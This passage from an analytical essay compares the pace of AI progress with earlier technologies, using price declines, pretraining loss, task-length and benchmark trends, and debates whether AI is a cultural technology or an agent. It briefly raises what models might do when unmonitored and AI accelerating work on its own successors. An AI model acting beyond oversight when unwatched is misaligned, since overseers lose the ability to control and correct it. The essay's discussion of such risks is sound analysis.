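The argument about agents has held up less well. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that systems able to explore the world and revise their beliefs were still very far from human abilities, and that making large models bigger would not turn them into agents. In this respect they compared large models to library catalogs. They also argued that models invent false statements because they have no conception of truth and falsity. But models, unlike catalogs, can find proofs that aren't already in the library. A model also doesn't need its own conception of truth if developers connect it to a proof checker or a program's test results, because the combined system can discard what is false and try again. Training increasingly uses such results too, so models now learn partly from whether their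 own attempts succeed, and not only from what people have written.

Farrell and colleagues can fairly reply that they expected models to find patterns across human knowledge that no individual could see, and that a new proof may well be an unexpected combination of known methods. Epoch's finding that models mostly reuse existing ideas is consistent with this view. However, much of what human mathematicians do would also fit that description, so the finding doesn't show whether AI is a cultural technology or an inventor.

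AI could also be both a social technology and an agent. A company is a social technology, made up of rules and records that coordinate thousands of people, but it also acts as an agent when it signs contracts, sues rivals and pursues a strategy that some of its employees dislike. A model can likewise consist of compressed human culture and still choose the next step in a task. In 2026, Farrell and Shalizi again called it a category error to see large models as agents in the making. Their view explains where the models' abilities came from, but not what people can do with them or what the models might do when unmonitored. Farrell and colleagues accept that artificial agents are possible in principle, and leave the question of how to handle them for later.

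The comparison by Farrell and colleagues is most useful for deciding what institutions a society should build around AI. Print eventually acquired editors, peer review and libel law, and banking acquired deposit insurance. Farrell and colleagues stress that people had to fight for these safeguards and keep revising them. The comparison is a poor guide to how much time there is to create such institutions for AI, because print had existed for two centuries before anyone founded a scientific journal.

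## How fast AI is changing compared with earlier technologies

The time available to build institutions around AI depends on how fast AI is changing. Researchers track the price of a given level of performance, how well models predict text, the length of the tasks models can finish, and their combined scores across many tests. None of these records goes back ten years.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

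Prices allow the most direct comparison with older technologies, because some price records cover a century or more. Luke Emberson and David Roodman published *The Plunging Price of Thought* for Epoch AI in September 2026. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes the results.

The study uses five benchmarks, covering mathematics (two benchmarks), PhD-level science, chess puzzles and other game puzzles. For each score and date, the researchers looked for the cheapest model that could reach that score. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article on the study, they considered both the price per token (a word or piece of a word) and the number of tokens each model used. Otherwise, a model with cheap tokens would seem inexpensive even if it wrote pages of reasoning before each answer.

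The price of achieving a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

| Technology | Period | Yearly fall in price | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed test score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 14 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 20 months |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 4.7 years |
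| Household electricity in the United States | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 14 years |

Roodman and Bye describe AI's price as falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing. Dividing 13 by 1.84 gives about 7, but price falls compound from year to year, so the right comparison is between logarithms:

ln 13 ÷ ln 1.84 ≈ 2.56 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 4.2

The price of sequencing took 4.2 years to fall as much as AI's price fell in one. By the same calculation, AI's price fell about 6 times faster than computing's, 18 times faster than batteries' and 54 times faster than electricity's.

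These ratios compare three years of AI with averages over several decades. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the computing record stops in 2001 and the electricity record in 1973, and that the researchers had to extrapolate AI prices from before 2023. Long averages also hide short periods of faster decline. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 20-fold between October 2007 and October 2008, when laboratories switched to a new method, and about 250-fold in the three years from October 2007. At AI's pace, prices would fall about 2,200-fold in three years, which is only about 1.4 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

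How fast AI prices fall also depends on when one starts counting. The price of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. In annual terms, the decline slows from about 75-fold to less than fivefold. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until its rivals catch up. This early premium may explain their most striking example, in which the price of a 75% score on the science test fell 725-fold in under eighteen months, from 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent. At the average rate, it would have fallen less than 50-fold.

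Many AI companies lose money, so subsidies could explain part of the fall in prices, but probably not most of it. Even if companies charged the full cost in 2023 and only a tenth of it in 2026, costs would still have fallen about 220-fold in three years, or sixfold a year.

More seriously, a benchmark doesn't test a whole job. Developers may tune models to well-known tests, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* explains, and few customers switch to the cheapest model every month. Finished work also needs checking. If a report costs $100, with $10 for AI and $90 for the person who checks it, free AI would lower the cost by only 10%.

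*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier and somewhat lower estimate, with prices falling between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. Even a 5-fold fall is far above the long-run rate of any older technology in the table. Coarser evidence suggests that the 13-fold rate goes back to 2021, so the price record shows an extremely fast trend from the start, with no jump or change of rate within AI.

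### How well models predict text

The clearest recent change of pace is in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Developers then test it on material they kept out of the training data, and calculate how far its predictions were off:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of successive OpenAI models on the company's own code. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, which corresponds to a probability of about 40%, and the newest models are below 0.8,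 or above 45%.

These seemingly small differences accompany large differences in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step, and the models below 0.8 have transformed mathematics and cybersecurity.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) used 13 models to measure how fast pretraining loss fell. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. They excluded OpenAI's newest internal model from the calculation.

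AI Impacts' measure gives a rough idea of the size of this change in pace. It is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the old rate, minus the time that passed. Ten months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.13.

0.13 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 5.9 years of progress at the old rate

5.9 − 0.8 ≈ 5 years early

Someone who extrapolated the old trend in February 2026 would have expected the loss seen in late 2026 to arrive around the beginning of 2032. The rate of change increased markedly, but arriving about five years early falls short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. AI Impacts would also compare each new model with the one before it. OpenAI produced several models in those ten months, so no single model was five years early.

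The result also depends on an unusually slow period. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the earlier fall happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when the loss dropped by 0.08 in a year or less. The new rate is at most about twice as fast as that. When a record is nearly flat, any real improvement looks years early, as happened with the height of buildings.

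With GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may explain part of the flat stretch. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the record understates progress during that stretch and exaggerates the later speed-up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI used little test material.

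gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had trouble making its pretraining larger for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. On this account, the steep fall is a delayed one, and the pace should drop again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power and only to a smaller extent to automation, though it adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

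### Sudden abilities on a gradual curve

OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to one with a loss of about 0.76. It then began to get one groundbreaking result after another. Nobody had predicted this would happen at 0.76, and Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

This is much like the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, which abruptly broke the speed record after years of gradual gains in range. A count of famous conjectures proved by AI would probably jump in the autumn of 2026, but it would have been zero for most of its history, and nobody had been keeping one as a measure of progress. Thezvi cautions that the timing doesn't prove the lower loss caused the breakthrough, because the models were also improving in other ways.

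Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. A faster decline can therefore shorten the warning before a sudden new ability, even if the loss never drops abruptly.

### The length of tasks that AI can finish

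METR's measure of task length is easier to connect to real work. The results below are the lengths of tasks that a model completes half the time, so they are much longer than the 1.5 and 3 hours that METR reported for 80% success in spring 2026. The results up to February 2026 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figure for Mythos comes from *Misplaced panic over AI progress* by the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI forecasts.

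| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Mythos | spring 2026 | about 16 hours |

The length of tasks that AI models could complete doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The pace seems to have changed, but the later results are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving few that could show where it would fail. If the true figure is 5 hours, the doubling time since o1 is just under five months, a modest speed-up. Epoch AI also estimated a modest acceleration, of 40%, beginning in October 2024.

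No single model was a large jump. Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the record that GPT-5.2 had set two months earlier, but if a doubling normally takes six months, it was only four months ahead of the trend.

Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that real engineers may be responsible for projects that last months or years. These are good reasons not to equate "16 hours" with two days of a programmer's job. They matter less for the trend, unless progress is much slower at higher success rates or on messier work.

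Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The length they could finish 50% of the time was also lower than METR's trend implies, and by OpenAI's October figures was probably no more than a few hours.

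The same data look better for AI at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could finish about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. The length of task agents can sometimes finish seems to be growing faster than the length they can finish reliably. One success in four may be enough for a researcher who can easily check the answer, but not for a company that wants an agent to handle its accounts unsupervised.

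METR's tests are also running out of hard tasks. Its November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). As models improve, the existing tests can show less precisely whether progress is speeding up.

### Scores on many tests combined

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, giving more credit for harder tests. Models can be compared even if they took different tests, so the index remains useful when models reach the top of one benchmark. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

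The best score has risen steadily since that change, so the index shows faster progress but no clear jump. Twenty-six months at 14 points a year is about 30 points, which would have taken five years at the old rate. That puts AI about three years ahead of the earlier trend. This estimate is rough because a point on the index has no fixed meaning. Going from 130 to 140 may add more or less usefulness than going from 140 to 150.

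Most other measures also show a change in 2024. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on four measures and found one on three, including task length and the index. On the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fits the whole record best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The acceleration may therefore be partly confined to the kinds of work that developers train for.

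METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, which would put them about a year ahead of their old trend. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, fits the data about as well. There are too few models to clearly distinguish a moderate jump plus a moderate acceleration from a larger acceleration alone.

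### Whether ten years is the right threshold for AI

AI Impacts chose its ten-year threshold for records that often go back centuries. OpenAI's published loss record covers four years, so a model would have to be ahead of the trend by more than twice the length of the record to qualify. The requirement is close to absurd for task length, because if that doubles every six months, a model ten years ahead of the trend after GPT-5.2 would raise it from about six hours to about 3,000 working years for one programmer.

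No AI model has passed the threshold on these measures, but this is not very informative, because a much smaller lead could matter a great deal. If a government plans to have safety rules ready in 2030, and the abilities it is worried about arrive five years ahead of the old trend, the rules will come too late.

But lowering the threshold to one year might make many ordinary releases count as discontinuities, because companies release major models every few months, at irregular intervals, and the results are noisy. It would also make AI look more discontinuous than earlier technologies simply because the standard had changed. A lower threshold would be fair only if researchers also applied it to the old records, many of which are too sparse to show a lead of one year.

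Another option is to measure jumps in doublings, regardless of how long they took. Nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times as powerful, weight for weight, as the best earlier explosives, or about eleven doublings in one step. Claude Opus 4.6 was a single doubling, and the trend already predicted a third of it. By this standard too, AI's individual steps have been small, but they have followed one another unusually quickly. At the pace since o1, eleven doublings would take a little over three years.

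How much a lead matters depends on who has to respond to it. A four-month lead hardly matters to a parliament but could matter to a company that updates its security twice a year.

### More spending or new methods

AI's recent gains come from both higher spending and new ideas, which can have different implications for future progress. The *Great Eastern* was huge mainly because its owners paid for a ship that size, and nobody built a larger one for decades. The ceramic superconductor of 1987 was a new discovery, and faster progress followed.

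The cost of training leading language models has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and the computing power used to train them has grown fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Another 90-fold increase like this one, which took about three years, would bring the company's spending to more than $3.5 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the output of the United States. To the extent that AI's progress depends on such growth, it will have to slow down eventually, unless AI starts to earn money on the same scale.

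The price study holds performance fixed. This matters because a company can get a better score by spending more, but that doesn't make last year's score cheaper. Chips account for only a small part of the fall in price. Their performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year, and at that rate chips alone would have taken more than six years to produce a 13-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. Competition explains some of the rest.

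New methods also account for much of the 2024 speed-up. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief scientist published the company's loss curve and compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Loss reflects only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model tries tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. IT之家's Chinese article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models.

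| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was a larger model with better pretraining, and it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher, so the gain must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. At 6 points a year, that gain would take about two and a half years. It took seven months, which would put o1 roughly two years ahead of the trend from GPT-4o. This is one of the clearest cases of a new method raising the record score. The method also gave companies something new to spend money on, so its effect soon becomes hard to separate from the effect of spending. OpenAI used far more computing power for the same kind of training in o3, and the score rose again.

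Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. That is less than about five times the common estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. If training computation had grown fivefold a year since then, the 2026 models would have taken more than a hundred times as much as GPT-4. Anthropic's progress therefore can't come mainly from larger training runs, although the company also uses computing power for experiments and for running its models.

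Some of the gain in task length could come from letting models run longer, at a higher cost per task. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this is not the main cause. One check, proposed in the discussion of that post, is to compare how fast task length and cost per task double. If task length doubled every four months and cost every three, then after a year agents would do tasks eight times as long at sixteen times the cost. Each hour of human work they replaced would cost twice as much, and this kind of progress would stop once hiring a person became cheaper.

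AI's work on its successors is a third possible cause of the acceleration, and the one with the most serious implications. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, questions this. The combined index sped up in 2024 because of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's did not speed up similarly until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. If reasoning training caused the first doubling and automation the second, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but in the public data they are not. Anthropic may instead have made the same improvement a year later.

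That explanation can't account for OpenAI's falling loss, because reinforcement learning doesn't affect that loss. But gw's explanation can, so both recent accelerations could have happened without AI as the main cause. Under both explanations, the gains should run out, because a company can catch up only once. If the loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate through 2027, or Anthropic's pace doubles again, delayed research and late adoption will become much less plausible causes.
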